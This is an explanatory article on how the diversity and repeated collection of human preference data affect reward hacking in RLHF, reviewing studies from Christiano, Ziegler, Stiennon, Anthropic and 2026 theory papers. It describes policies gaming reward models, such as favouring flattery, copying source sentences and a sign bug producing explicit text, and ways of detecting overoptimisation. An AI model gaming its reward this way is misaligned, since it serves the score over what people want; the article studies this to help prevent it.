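# How the diversity and repeated collection of human preference data affect reward hacking in RLHF

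## How human comparisons become a reward, and how optimisation exploits it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether a summary is faithful or a reply is helpful. Most people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one, so developers usually collect comparisons. A comparison is one judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The people who make these judgements are called raters, and raters whom a company hires through an online work platform are called crowd workers.

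Having raters judge every answer a model produces in training would be too expensive, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices and supplies the scores. Its predictions contain mistakes, and a model trained against it for long enough tends to learn to exploit them. Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without giving people what they want. One remedy is to ask more raters and to keep collecting their judgements on the newest model's answers. How well that works depends a good deal on what kind of mistake the model is exploiting.

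### One turn of the cycle

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the cycle to a narrow task, summarising Reddit posts. The team started with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. Raters saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one; the released dataset contains 64,832 of these choices. The summaries came from the current policy (the language model being trained), the starting model, the people who wrote the posts, and various baselines. The team then trained a reward model, a copy of the starting model with an added output that gives a single score for a post and its summary. Finally, the policy wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable. Raters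 can then compare the new policy's summaries to begin another round.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to InstructGPT, OpenAI's early general assistant, with about 40 contractors as raters. To save time, the team had each rater rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of four yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, but these overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The number of comparisons can therefore overstate how much information the raters provided.

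Both papers describe a loop, but neither team ran it cleanly. Stiennon's team changed its collection and training procedures as the labels came in. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used answers from models trained only to imitate human demonstrations, and some used answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

### From choices to scores

A reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to the choices people make. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

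P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A scores 2 points more than B, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the predicted chance is 1/1.135, or about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 2 points, the loss is 0.13 if the rater picked A and 2.13 if the rater picked B, so confident mistakes dominate the fit.

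The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. This means a high score does not guarantee that an answer is good in absolute terms. A comparison also doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer. In Zhao's example, a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The reward model has to infer from many such cases whether raters preferred caution or length, and it may learn to reward length.

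### Why training finds the mistakes

We can treat the reward model's score as an answer's true quality plus an error. Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, whether the high score comes from quality or from error. If people would like two answers equally but the reward model overrates one, training shifts probability towards the overrated answer.

Developers limit the damage with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximises the average of

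score − β × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL distance (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of its starting point. Software usually charges the penalty token by token, a token being a word or piece of a word, and adds the reward model's score once at the end. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including it: the penalty preserves variety in the policy's output, and it keeps that output close to the kind of text on which the reward model had learned.

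Zhao proves that the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This result determines how much protection the penalty gives. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates an answer by half a point. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a modest mistake, equivalent to predicting that 62% of raters would prefer the answer to an equally good rival when the true figure is 50%. Yet the optimal policy multiplies the overrated answer's probability relative to that rival by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. Real training stops short of the optimal policy but moves towards it.

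Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with penalties ranging from strong to weak, and had raters compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. Further training made them worse while the reward model's predictions stayed high, and eventually the predictions ran opposite to raters' preferences. Overoptimisation means training past the point where the score still rises but true quality falls. The team also found it when they optimised ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts word overlap with a reference summary, so it is not limited to learned rewards. With ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level.

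The KL penalty is also limited in principle. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that it shrinks the region that training searches but does not correct the faulty score. Some recent methods for training reasoning models drop the penalty, though at least one of them gets its reward from fixed rules instead of a model of human preferences.

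### Coverage

The reward model's mistakes are concentrated among kinds of answer that the raters have seen little of. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that high scores usually go with real quality early on, and that strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data. Coverage is how well the compared answers represent the answers that the policy now produces. For a single kind of answer, it can be measured by dividing the answer's probability under the current policy by its probability in the data. Coverage is good when this ratio is near 1 and poor when it is large. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest such ratio over all prompts and answers as its strictest measure of coverage.

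Suppose that a type of answer, such as one that opens by praising the question, makes up 0.1% of the answers in the preference data. Ten thousand pairs contain 20,000 answers, so raters saw this type about 20 times. If training raises it to 30% of the policy's output, 300 times its share in the data, the scores for all those answers are still based on about 20 judgements.

Twenty judgements can easily mislead. If people are indifferent to the praise, each comparison is a coin toss, and 13 or more of the 20 will favour it about one time in eight. A reward model that learned from those 20 alone would then overrate the type by about 0.6 points or more. A real reward model also generalises from similar answers, which may reduce the error or add to it. If β is 0.1 and all other answers have equal rewards, an error of 0.6 points is enough to raise a probability from 0.001 to 0.3. A language model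 can produce many rare types of answer, so some will be overrated by chance, and training will make those common.

Ordinary checks would miss this. The type occurs in about 0.2% of the original pairs, so a reward model could misjudge every one of them and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on a held-out sample. The KL distance wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it is only about 1.5 in the example. By comparison, Stiennon's team published samples from a heavily optimised policy with a KL distance of 250. Song and colleagues make the general point that a policy can stay within a fixed KL distance of its starting point and still have an enormous coverage ratio for some answers.

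Collecting more comparisons of the old kind is a poor way to correct the reward model's overrating of praising answers. In Stiennon's experiments, each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. A team would need three million pairs of the old kind for praising answers to appear 6,000 times. They would appear as often in 10,000 fresh comparisons, meaning comparisons between answers from the latest policy. About 4,200 of those fresh comparisons would pair a praising answer with another type of answer, which is plenty to expose an overrating of 0.6 points.

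*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves that the gap between the policy's average score and its average true reward is at most the reward model's typical error multiplied by a coverage coefficient. The typical error is the root mean squared error on the reward model's own training distribution. The coverage coefficient is the root mean square of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under that distribution, and it grows as the policy moves away from the distribution. For the praising answer, the coefficient is about 9.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model that is wrong by 0.5 about this type of answer and right about everything else has a typical error of only 0.016 on the original data. Under the new policy, it overrates answers by 0.15 on average, almost exactly the limit the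 theorem allows. More preference data can lower the typical error, and data closer to the current policy can lower the coefficient, but the paper derives no rule for dividing a budget between them.

### Diverse in what?

"Diverse preference data" can mean diverse prompts, answers or raters, and a dataset can vary widely in one but little in the others. A million different prompts do little to stop a reward model from overrating answers that praise the user if one old model wrote all the replies.

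Prompt diversity is the range of things users ask. The InstructGPT team took at most 200 prompts from any one user and told its raters to invent varied tasks, yet more than 96% of the data was in English. Answer diversity depends on which models, and which versions of them, wrote the answers being compared. Most of the effort developers put into repeated data collection goes into this second kind. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that each family of models has its own writing patterns, so comparisons between a model's own answers are more useful for training it than comparisons between other models' answers. He adds that the need for such data "is not well documented". Vendors typically deliver comparisons in weekly batches, and Anthropic retrained on a weekly schedule in its 2022 experiment.

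Tang and colleagues split their coverage coefficient along the same lines, into a factor for prompts and a factor for answers. They include no factor for raters because the theory assumes a single true reward. The Bradley–Terry model makes the same simplification. If half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the fitted scores come out equal, as they would if every rater were indifferent.

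Ouyang and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much the choice of raters matters. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the groups that had supplied the training data. The loss is small, but all five groups came from one pool that had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about people who would have failed it.

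### Too few comparisons, or wrong ones

In the example of the praising answer, the reward model went wrong because there were too few verdicts to show that raters had no settled liking for praise. A reward model can also go wrong when comparisons are plentiful, because the raters themselves favour something that developers do not want, or that the raters would reject on reflection. Lambert lists several such preferences, including those for long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and replies that flatter the user or agree with what the user already believes. Written instructions to raters often don't mention these preferences.

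It can be hard to tell from outside which fault is responsible. A reward model that favours long answers, for example, may have learned this from raters, who often do favour them. Stiennon's team tested their larger reward model on summaries that people had improved by shortening. It scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges chose that version 76.4% of the time. The raters were a better guide here than the model trained on raters' choices, and more comparisons of the right kind would probably have helped.

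Raters' random errors matter less than their shared biases. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and careless errors in both directions cancel out as the data grow. But ten thousand more comparisons from people who like flattery make the reward model more confident that flattery deserves a high reward. The typical error in Tang's theorem stays high because the theorem measures it against the true reward, which nobody can determine from the raters' choices.

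New comparisons can make up for scarce data if they are collected early enough. If the probability of the praising answer had already reached 0.99 before raters were asked again, only about 200 of 10,000 new pairs would compare it with a different answer, and comparing two answers with the same fault gives no information about that fault. This is one reason to mix in answers from older policies.

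It is less clear that new comparisons can correct a bias that raters share. Raters who hardly noticed a mannerism in one answer may tire of it once it appears in every third answer. Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic, hypothesising that policies and reward models adapt to each other over repeated rounds and often settle on shared blind spots. Experiments that replace the raters with a larger "gold" reward model cannot decide between these possibilities, because they treat that model's scores as correct by definition. They can show how long new comparisons delay the errors caused by too little data, but evidence about the errors that raters share has to come from people.

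## Feedback collected once compared with feedback collected during training

Researchers tested the timing of human feedback on video games before they tested it on language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Raters compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices under the Bradley–Terry rule, and the agent trained on the reward model's scores. Rating, reward-model training and agent training ran at the same time, so raters kept seeing the agent's current behaviour.

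The team then removed one part of the method at a time. In one variant, it collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, when the agent could do almost nothing. It used the same number of comparisons as before, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. The agents did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and its rallies endlessly repeated the same sequence of strokes.

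Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. A program chose between the clips using the true score, so poor coverage was enough to cause the failure without careless or biased raters. This is an extreme case, because the agents started from random behaviour, whereas a language model starts out writing fluent text.

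### The first tests on language

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, in a cheerful style for one task and with vivid physical description for the other. In the other two tasks, it summarized Reddit posts and news articles. Raters saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

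In offline collection, raters judged only the starting model's outputs. In online collection, they judged the current policy's outputs throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from scratch on pooled data. Raters then compared the two resulting policies on 1,024 texts per task.

| Task | Judgements used for each policy | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
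|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit comparison, but its results table has 64%.)

Neither online collection nor quadrupling the offline data from 5,000 judgements to 20,000 made a real difference to style. This suggests that the reward model already judged cheerfulness well and had few errors for new judgements to correct. Summaries can go wrong in more ways, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate ones.

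The summarisation result is weaker evidence than its sample of 1,024 texts suggests. Sampling error on percentages like these is only about 1.6 points, but two training runs with identical settings can also produce policies of different quality, and Ziegler and colleagues could not afford to repeat runs with human raters. On Reddit posts, their policy trained on 60,000 online judgements lost to the one trained on 30,000 by 40% to 60%. The extra judgements are unlikely to have done harm, so that 20-point gap might reflect variation between runs, and online collection's lead of 28 or 30 points could also be partly luck.

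A different problem is that the online policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they also slightly preferred a trivial program that copied the first three sentences of each text. Copying does keep a summary accurate. The team checked 30 of the policy's summaries from each dataset and found no unsupported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. But the team suspected that some raters were using copied text as a quick check for accuracy and were rewarding the copying itself. Team members agreed with one another on the best of four outputs about 60% of the time, and with the hired raters less than half the time.

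New judgements could not have corrected this, because the raters liked copied summaries. The 64% and 65% in the table also come from these raters. Those figures show that online collection matched the raters' preferences better, which does not necessarily mean that it produced better summaries.

### The trouble with continuous collection

Continuous collection was also hard to run. A bug in data gathering, reward modelling or policy training could break the whole system, and the team could rarely debug one component without switching back to offline data. One bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that kind of text. The team was asleep during the run and found the problem when it had finished. They suggest letting any rater halt training.

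Collecting feedback during training harmed quality control most. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, normally screened them by mixing in test questions with known answers. Those questions used outputs from the starting model, so as the policy changed, raters could increasingly tell the tests from the real work. By the time the company identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's judgements. The team blamed the limits of its results on poor data quality, which online collection had made worse.

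Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting feedback in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. This leaves time to check the raters' work, and the team can still pool all the data. Anthropic's weekly rounds in 2022 took a similar form. The drawback is that the policy trains for a whole round against a reward model that nobody is correcting.

### What offline data has to cover

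These experiments suggest that old comparisons are only sometimes enough. Song and colleagues try to say when, by comparing standard RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons. They use "online" to mean that the policy writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them, but no rater sees those answers, and the comparisons used to train the reward model stay fixed.

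DPO provably needs global coverage, which means that for every possible policy, the ratio between an answer's probability under that policy and its probability in the data must stay below some limit. Since one possible policy always gives the same bizarre answer, the data must give every possible answer a reasonable chance of appearing. Real data cannot do this, because a summary of 75 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 has more than 10^352 possible forms. The limit would have to be at least that large, which makes a guarantee multiplied by it worthless.

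DPO can make a model more likely to give answers that are missing from the preference data. Suppose the starting policy gives two equally good answers 50% of the time each and never gives a third. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the compared answers have changed relative to each other. If training moves the policy to 45%, 45% and 10%, the loss doesn't change, because the probabilities of the first two answers have changed by the same factor. But one answer in ten is now one that no rater has judged. Real language models give no answer a probability of exactly zero, but very rare answers can become more likely in the same way.

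Standard RLHF catches this leak because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own answers. It therefore needs only partial coverage, which limits the ratio for policies within a certain KL distance of the starting point. Song and colleagues derive that distance from the size of the scores. If the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1, a policy can gain at most 2 points by moving, so with a penalty strength β of 0.1, the penalty outweighs any possible gain beyond a KL distance of 20. A policy at that distance can still give half its probability to an answer that the starting policy would produce about once in 10^18 attempts, so the theorem still requires the ratio to stay reasonably small.

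The paper also tests a hybrid that trains on the fixed comparisons with DPO and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled answers. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid had a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, and a KL distance of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for plain DPO. Some of the advantage of training on fresh answers therefore comes without any new human judgement, so a direct comparison of online RLHF and offline DPO can't show how much the raters contributed.

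### Why each round can make the next one more informative

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where every round brings new labels. "On-policy" means that the current policy wrote the answers being compared. In each round of their algorithm, the policy writes n pairs of answers, a labeller picks the winner of each pair, and DPO fits the next policy to that round's comparisons alone.

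The proof describes each answer by a list of numerical features, and assumes that the ideal policy differs from the starting policy only in how it weights those features. Call the distance between a policy's weights and the ideal weights its error, r. If the ideal policy's answers vary in ways that the current policy's answers hardly do, comparisons between current answers carry little information about those differences. The paper's coverage measure, C(r), expresses this as a ratio of variation, taking the worst policy with an error of at most r. It is 1 when the error is zero and can grow as fast as exp(2r). Leaving out constants and logarithms, one round gives

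(new error)² ≈ C(old error) / n

Lower error therefore improves coverage, which makes the next n comparisons more informative. In the worst case, C(r) = exp(2r). If the starting error is 3 and the first batch is just large enough to reduce it to 1, C falls from about 403 to 7.4. A second batch of the same size reduces the error to 0.14, a third to 0.057 and a fourth to 0.053, when batch size is the limiting factor. If all four batches came from the starting policy, C would stay at 403 and the final error would be 0.5. Reaching 0.053 that way would take about 90 times as many comparisons.

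By the theorem, the on-policy method's error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. If the starting error is R and the target error is ε, any offline method needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons proportional to C(R)/ε². The on-policy method needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) × log(R/ε). Poor initial coverage therefore increases the number of comparisons an offline method needs for every gain in precision. In the on-policy method, initial coverage determines the batch size, and the number of batches grows only slowly as the target error shrinks.

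The guarantee holds only if each batch is larger than about C(R). Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no method sampling from the starting policy can avoid this requirement in the first round. If the starting policy almost never writes the good answer, raters rarely get the chance to choose it.

Under a somewhat stronger assumption about how coverage improves, the batches can shrink after the first, as long as the last one is large enough for the precision required. Both of the older experiments also collected more labels early on, and neither saved a large batch for the end. Christiano's team halved its rate of questions each time the length of training doubled, and Ziegler's team planned to collect three quarters of the later labels by the halfway point.

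### On-policy and off-policy training compared

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on Reddit summaries, using a reward model in place of human labellers. One policy was trained for five on-policy rounds. The other, which they call off-policy, made five passes over the comparisons from the first round. A separate language model judged the results, and the team averaged them over five runs. The on-policy version kept improving, while the off-policy version levelled off early and then got worse after its first pass.

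This result is weaker support than it looks, because the on-policy version also received new labels in every round and had trained on about five times as many comparisons by the end. The off-policy version reused the same data five times, which can cause overfitting regardless of which policy wrote the answers. A fairer test would have given it four more batches of newly labeled answers from the starting policy. Christiano's ablation did hold the number of comparisons fixed, although it didn't test language tasks.

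The second experiment used Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta, with another reward model supplying the labels. Performance was measured as the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard chat benchmark. The starting model scored 32.0%. Three passes of off-policy DPO over fixed data raised this to 41.3%, and three on-policy rounds produced 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. On-policy training was therefore slightly worse than off-policy training after one round and better from the second round on.

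More rounds did not help every method. REBEL, an earlier algorithm that trains the policy to match differences in a reward model's scores, peaked at 43.8% in its third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues had predicted a decline because REBEL measures its KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, so the effects of successive rounds multiply. In the earlier example, an error of half a point multiplied an answer's relative probability by 148. Three such rounds against the same reward model would multiply it by more than three million.

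A modified version that subtracts what earlier rounds have already learned was still improving in round five, at 44.1%. The differences are small and the paper doesn't report their spread, so the evidence for the decline is weak. The arithmetic is a better reason to worry, because repeating rounds without correcting the reward model can speed up reward hacking if the penalty's reference point moves with the policy.

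### Whether the policy has to explore

In much of the theory of learning by trial and error, a learner should deliberately try options it is unsure about. A learner that always picks the option with the highest estimated reward may underrate a good option, stop choosing it and never discover the mistake. The usual remedy is optimism, which means adding a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain options. Several theoretical papers apply this to RLHF, although computing the bonus for a large language model is usually impractical.

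Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that the bonus is unnecessary under certain conditions. In each round, the current best policy writes one answer and the starting policy writes the other. A labeller compares them, the learner refits its reward model to all the data so far, and the next policy is the best one under that model. The total shortfall against the ideal policy over T rounds grows in proportion to log T. In earlier results for preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, it grew with the square root of T. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 9 instead of 100.

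The KL penalty makes this possible. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy can raise or lower any answer's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β) relative to the starting policy. It never reduces an answer's probability to zero, so a learner that follows its best estimate keeps sampling every answer that might turn out to be good. Half of the answers also come from the starting policy, which adds to this coverage.

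The result rests on several assumptions:

- The goal includes the KL penalty, and rewards are bounded.
- The true reward, or the true pattern of preferences, is among the functions that the model can represent.
- The learner finds the best-fitting function and the best policy for it exactly.
- One answer in every pair comes from the starting policy.

The theorem's guarantee also includes a multiplier of exp(1/β). Wu and colleagues set β to 1 in their simulations, so the multiplier is about 2.7. According to Kim and colleagues, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice. The multiplier is about 22,000 at 0.1 and about 10^43 at 0.01. Reward scales vary, so these numbers don't transfer exactly to real systems, but we can infer little from a guarantee this large about a budget of a few hundred thousand comparisons. The simulations are also tiny, with six possible answers and five-dimensional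 features, and even there the optimistic methods did slightly better.

Still, exploration may matter less for reward hacking than for learning in general. In reward hacking, a policy trained to maximize the reward model's score produces many answers that the model overrates, so raters who see its output will see those answers. Exploration mainly finds good answers that the reward model underrates. Christiano's team had tried a simple form of exploration, choosing the clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, and found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

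Exploration has a clearer role when the starting policy rarely produces good answers. For that case, Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid method that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed in advance to spread the comparisons evenly over all the features. In theory, this method needs only two rounds and doesn't depend on initial coverage. But it requires knowing the relevant features and working out the best spread of answers for every prompt, which is hard to do for a chat model. The paper's main experiments don't include this method.

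### One true reward

The theorems of Song and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, and half of those by Wu and colleagues, assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a single true reward. The other half of Wu and colleagues' theorems allow any pattern of preferences, including circular ones in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But these more general theorems still assume one fixed probability that A beats B, and they use it to define the ideal policy. If the same trick fools most raters, answers that use it count as better under that definition.

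Kim and colleagues assume an exact labeller, and note that with any other labeller the policy will converge to that labeller's preferences. Their theorem for policies that learn directly from a reward model's scores bounds the final error by the largest of three terms. The first shrinks as the batch grows and the second shrinks with every round. The third is the reward model's own error, which neither more data nor more rounds reduces. Ziegler's raters liked copied sentences, so they would have set the same kind of lower limit on the error, and more rounds would only have brought the policy to copying sooner.

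## Anthropic's 2022 experiment with weekly rounds of crowd-worker feedback

Ziegler and colleagues had advised other teams to collect feedback in batches. Three years later, Anthropic did this on a larger scale to train a general chat assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes about 162,000 comparisons. For the last 22,000, raters judged answers from policies that the team replaced roughly every week.

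The team also let raters decide for themselves what counted as helpful, hoping that many varied judgements would make up for the lack of checks on each one. The paper's experiments provide a fair amount of evidence about repeated collection but almost none about the diversity of the crowd.

### How the raters worked

Raters asked for help in a chat window with any task that involved only text. For each message, they saw two answers, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from that answer, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Raters also marked how strong each preference was. The team discarded the comparisons with the weakest marking and weighted the rest equally.

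The harmlessness data came from separate red-teaming conversations, in which raters tried to provoke the model into offensive or dangerous answers. At each turn they chose the more harmful of the model's two answers and the conversation continued from that one, a design that later caused problems.

Bai and colleagues warned raters about invented facts and web addresses but didn't define "helpful" or "harmful" for them. They also didn't filter out raters whose choices often differed from other people's, and Anthropic's researchers later agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. Bai's team hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. They never built the smaller dataset, so they couldn't test this.

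The team had a reason for not filtering. When they asked raters to review one another's conversations, those who often brought up difficult subjects tended to get low agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two answers on such subjects. Filtering by agreement would have removed some of these people and left easier, more uniform conversations. Frequent model updates also made filtering harder, much as they had for Ziegler's team.

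Instead the team spot-checked the raters' writing, on the theory that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. The limited evidence doesn't support this theory. Raters' scores as reviewers of other people's conversations matched poorly with the team's opinion of the raters' own conversations, though the review scores were too noisy to refute the theory.

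### Who the crowd was

Early in the project, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. If five of them had all preferred bulleted lists, that preference would have influenced about a fifth of the comparisons.

The team kept the best of these prolific workers, who came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and hired others through the freelance platform Upwork. This "select" group had about 30 members, half from each platform. The Mechanical Turk workers usually made 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, because Mechanical Turk pays by the task, while Upwork can pay by the hour.

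Anthropic also used a broader group of Mechanical Turk workers, 115 of whom answered a demographic survey. This group worked less regularly and mostly did red-teaming, so the helpfulness comparisons probably came mainly from the select group of about 30. Because the team collected only helpfulness comparisons in the weekly rounds, the data it kept renewing probably came from a much narrower group than the red-teaming data, which it gathered mostly once.

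In *RLHF Deciphered*, a review of the field, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) cite the project as an example of recruiting raters from varied backgrounds and report that it required raters to have a master's degree. They appear to have misread "Masters", a qualification that Amazon gives to workers with a good record. Among the workers who responded to Anthropic's own survey, 40 of the 115 general workers and 5 of the 28 select workers had only finished high school or attended some college.

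### Three tranches of comparisons

The team divided its data by the kind of model that wrote the answers.

| Tranche | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n | The starting model, with a reward model choosing among its answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained with RLHF, updated about weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

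The starting model had 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic had trained it to behave as though it had just read a prompt full of examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For the second tranche, the team used best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers (usually 16 here) and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. That reward model was trained on the base tranche.

"Online" means that raters judged answers from recent policies, as in Ziegler's experiments. In each round, Anthropic trained new reward models on pooled data, then trained new policies against those models.

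Each weekly batch contained about 4,400 comparisons, less than 5% of the helpfulness data the team already had. By the end of the project, the online data still made up only 19% of the helpfulness comparisons. If it made a large difference, the reason has to be which responses were compared rather than the number of comparisons.

### Finding the point where two reward models disagree

Anthropic had little other protection against reward hacking. It set the strength of the KL penalty at 0.001, and the KL distance usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered a policy's reward by less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. By Zhao's formula, if the reward model overrated an answer by half a point, a penalty this weak would let the optimal policy multiply that answer's relative probability by exp(500). The policies stayed far from that optimum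 because training ended early, so the team needed to know how long training could safely run.

Asking raters to compare policies at every stage would have been slow and expensive. Instead, the team randomly split the 140,000 comparisons of the first two tranches in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained policies against one reward model (the "train" model) and used the other (the "test" model) to score the same answers. Both scores should rise if a policy improves in a way that raters like, but only the train model's score should rise if the policy exploits a mistake peculiar to that model.

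The two scores agreed closely until the policy had written about 150,000 answers during training. After that, the train model scored the policy higher than the test model did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, and policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter one.

This method is good at catching errors caused by scarce data. If answers containing praise looked good in one half of the data only by chance, the reward model trained on the other half would usually not make the same error, and the two models' scores would diverge as praise became common.

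Comparing reward models trained on separate halves of the data can't catch mistakes that both halves contain. The same people judged the answers in both halves, and the same models wrote them. If Ziegler's raters had supplied the data, both reward models would have rewarded copied sentences, and their scores would have risen together. Both reward models also began as the same pretrained network, so they may give similar scores to kinds of answer that appear in neither half. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures make the experiment inconclusive.

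The figure of 150,000 therefore doesn't mark the start of overoptimisation. True quality could have stopped improving earlier, if the policy was exploiting a mistake shared by both reward models. It could also have kept improving for a while after, because a growing gap means only that the train model overstates the gains. The figure is also specific to the set-up. Each reward model had only half the data, and the policies were limited to 32 tokens per answer, compared with 128 in the other experiments, which left little room to exploit a bias towards long answers.

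In the same runs, the reward model's score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL distance for much of training, so doubling the gain in score took about four times the distance. Later researchers built on this finding. This happens because, when a policy has changed only a little, the score grows in proportion to the change, while the KL distance grows with the square of the change. But the relationship holds for the reward model's score, which can keep rising in this way after true quality has stopped tracking it.

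### Fresh comparisons where scores are high

The reward models were also less accurate when both answers had high scores. Bai and colleagues give three reasons: good answers may be harder to tell apart, their scores lie close together, and the data contained few of them. Retraining on new comparisons can correct only the last of these.

The team's remedy was to add comparisons between the policy's own answers to the data pool. A policy trained to maximise the reward model's score will mostly write high-scoring answers, where data is lacking, so these comparisons should make the next reward model more accurate in that region. The next policy can then train further before it runs into serious mistakes, and the team could repeat the process indefinitely.

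Chaudhari and colleagues repeat this account as fact and describe repeated collection as effective, though expensive and slow. Anthropic had presented the cause as a belief and the remedy as a hypothesis. Its measurements are consistent with the hypothesis but don't isolate it from the other two reasons.

Relying on the newest policy alone was also risky. RLHF narrows the range of a model's output, so two answers from a well-trained policy are often alike, and comparing them provides little information for training the reward model. The team therefore deployed several policies at once, some from different stages of one training run and others from different weekly rounds. It also deployed policies trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

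Suppose the latest policy uses a certain mannerism in 95% of its answers and an earlier version used it in 10%. Two answers from the latest policy will differ in whether they use the mannerism only 9.5% of the time, but a pair with one answer from each version will differ 86% of the time, about nine times as often.

Any diversity that came from deploying several policies was among the answers, so it could have an effect even with a single rater. Bai and colleagues write only that using several policies "perhaps" made the data more diverse. They also wanted to compare the policies with one another, and they didn't test the effect of this variety separately.

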